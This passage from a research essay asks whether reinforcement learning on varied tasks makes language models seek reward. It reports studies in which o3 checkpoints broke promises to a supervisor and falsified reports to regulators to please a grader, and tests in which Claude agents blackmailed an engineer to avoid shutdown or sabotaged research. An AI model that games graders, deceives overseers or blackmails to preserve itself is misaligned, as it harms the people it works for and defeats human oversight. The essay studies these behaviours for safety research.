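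A more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Even when reasoning about reward starts out very rare, enough diversity can make it dominant by the end of training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where it becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, as in the simple count.

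But the pattern that training favours needn't be a motive. Arithmetic and checking one's work also help with many kinds of task. These are the general habits in step 4 of the persistence argument, and a model can have them without any lasting goal. Following instructions applies to as many tasks as pleasing the grader does, and earns the same score wherever the grader rewards what the instructions ask for. The scores can differ when the grader makes mistakes. If a program can pass its tests by cheating, a model that aims to please the grader will score well on some tasks where an obedient model fails, and training will favour it on those tasks.

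### How a trait spreads

Biologists use an equation by George Price to calculate how selection changes a population, and it also works for a model's responses. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response *y*, and let z(y) be 1 if the response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's rate is then T = Σ π(y) · z(y). A training step multiplies the probability of each response by some number w(y). These multipliers average 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1, so the rate changes by

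ΔT = Σ π(y) · w(y) · z(y) − Σ π(y) · z(y) = Cov(w, z).

Training therefore makes a trait more common when responses with that trait tend to score higher, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher scores. Suppose half of a model's programs contain comments, and 60% of those work, compared with 40% of the others. If a training step multiplies the probability of every working program by 1.2 and of every broken one by 0.8, the share with comments rises from 50% to 52%, even though the grader ignored the comments.

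*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on this effect. In one, a hidden measure of quality determined the reward, and the researchers added a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative. A trait that none of the responses showed could not spread, however useful it would have been.

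A model could end up with the same motive in all its tasks even if the motive never helped with any of them. It could also have a motive in only some tasks. Suppose a model tends to score high in programming and low in conversation when it considers what the grader checks. If it can tell the two kinds of task apart, it may learn to consider this only when it programs.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. These measurements let people compare arguments about those pressures quantitatively. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

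Even if training on varied tasks pushes models towards seeking reward, how strongly this affects a real model depends on which behaviours it produced during training, how good its graders were and how well it could learn each task separately.

### When the grader and the developer disagree

It is hard to tell from a model's work whether it is trying to please its grader, because a grader who rewards honest answers will get them both from an honest model and from one that wants the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two by changing what models believe about the grader and checking whether their behaviour changes to match.

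The researchers gave the model the new belief by training it further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. If they had only put the belief in the prompt, the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and chosen whatever it thought the testers wanted to see. One copy of the model was trained on documents describing a world where OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. A second copy was trained on documents describing the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so neither copy had an example of such behaviour to imitate.

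Each set needed two authorities with opposite preferences because, in early trials with only one, the models tended to assume that the others shared its preferences. A model that wanted to serve its users might then adopt the grader's style because it thought users would like it too.

Let *R*₁ be how often the model uses single quotes when the grader prefers them and the leadership doesn't, and let *R*₂ be how often it uses them when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

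Δ = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

A positive number means the model follows the grader. Log odds allow fair comparisons between habits that start out rare and those that start out common.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way.

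They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so these weren't the o3 that the public used. For each checkpoint, they tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law on three matters of coding style. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint and evaluated them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

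On average across those tasks, late checkpoints sided with the grader more often than early ones did, whichever authority was on the other side. Results stayed flat or changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so it's unlikely that the later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear in short Python exercises but smaller and less certain in longer programming work.

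Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers repeated the test on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish its job.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

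In each case, the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

This is the best evidence so far for the selection argument, because one unwritten aim influenced choices as different as punctuation and lying. But the checkpoints differed in how much training they had received, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of task variety. To isolate it, researchers could train two copies of the same model for the same number of attempts, one copy on ten kinds of task and the other on a thousand, and compare the results.

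The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. Perhaps Olmo's training was shorter or less varied, or its graders were harder to fool, but comparing two unrelated models can't show which of these explains the difference.

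Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. They suggest that in ordinary chat a model might go by what usually satisfies users, and think about graders only when a task resembles its training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current AIs as still "somewhat incoherent" but as increasingly seeming to come from motives centred on doing well in training and tests.

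### Lessons that stay local and lessons that spread

Developers also train models to have certain values, and some of those values have held in fewer contexts than expected. In tests with fictional scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, AI agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This training had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it didn't carry over well to agents that could send emails and act on their own. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

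The obvious remedy was to train the model on cases like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI has an unethical way to achieve its goal but doesn't use it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these and on several alternatives, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
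| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, where the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, where it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these cases with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The result in the last row is surprising. In that training, a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks to them about it, whereas in the tests the AI has the dilemma and must act. Training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about cases that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a broader, automated check for misbehaviour, where training on cases like the tests had helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training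 it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The advice was effective because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the subject of the advice doesn't explain the effect.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In similar experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through further reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so these experiments didn't test whether the values would survive pressure to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues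 don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

Variety helped here too. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the safety conversations, the model improved faster on the tests, even though the tools were of no use there. Researchers at OpenAI have also trained a model to show traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects. It did better on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks than a model that had the same amount of training without these conversations.

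These results support the part of the selection argument that links variety to generality, but they don't show that reward in particular is the motive that spreads. Reasons and descriptions of character can also spread, sometimes from very little text. Value compilation would lead us to expect a model to automatically merge whatever it learns into one set of ends, and the failures are evidence against this. Claude had learned to behave well in conversation, but its work as an agent didn't lead it to apply the lesson there until its developers changed the training.

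### A shared motive and a shared goal

A model can have the same motive in every run without the runs sharing a common goal. Similarly, every player in a chess club may want to win her own game, but no player will lose on purpose so that someone at the next table can win. One model with this kind of motive is the classic reward-seeker, which, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, wants high reward on the current episode.

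Suppose such a model does one job on Monday and another on Tuesday. In outcome *x*, Monday's job scores 90 and Tuesday's scores 50. In outcome *y*, they score 80 and 100. Monday's run prefers *x* because it aims only for a high score on Monday's job, and Tuesday's run likewise prefers *y*. The two runs rank the same outcomes in opposite orders, so the model doesn't have a context-invariant objective, even though "get a high score on this job" describes its goal on both days. A model that satisfied Claim C might try to raise the total score over both jobs, in which case it would prefer *y* on both days.

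A shared motive can also leave a lot undecided. If two programs would both get full marks, a desire for high marks gives the model no reason to prefer one, so its choice will depend on its other habits. Even the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 13% of the time when it believed the grader would have rewarded breaking it. The experiment shows which way the grader's preferences push the model, but not how much honesty the model would give up for a higher mark, let alone whether that amount is the same in every task.

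Højmark and colleagues add that their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. The second kind of model would have a goal that lasts beyond the current task and would please graders only as a means to that goal.

An extension of their method could test whether the motive includes the scores of later runs. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents about a shared folder where it can leave notes. One copy would learn that these notes raise the scores of later runs on unrelated tasks, and the other would learn that they have no effect on those scores. Both would learn that writing a note lowers the current task's score by 5 points and that users and developers don't want any notes. A model motivated only by its current score should write equally few notes in either case.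 If the first copy wrote many more than the second, that would be evidence of a goal that extends across runs.

The researchers could then vary how many points the model must give up in one task to gain points in another, and test whether its choices fit a single set of exchange rates. Suppose the model will give up one point in programming for two in medicine, and one in medicine for three in booking flights. If one ranking governs all three, the model should give up one point in programming for six in booking flights. A very different rate would suggest that it makes each comparison separately.

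Researchers could test whether a model seeks approval only as a means by teaching it that graders still give scores but that the scores no longer affect its training or use. A model that pursues high scores for their own sake would continue, while one that pursues them to protect something else could stop.

After a negative result in any of these tests, the researchers would have to check the model's memory in that setting before drawing conclusions about its motives. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the invented facts during some kinds of task, so a model might write no notes simply because it had forgotten what they were for.
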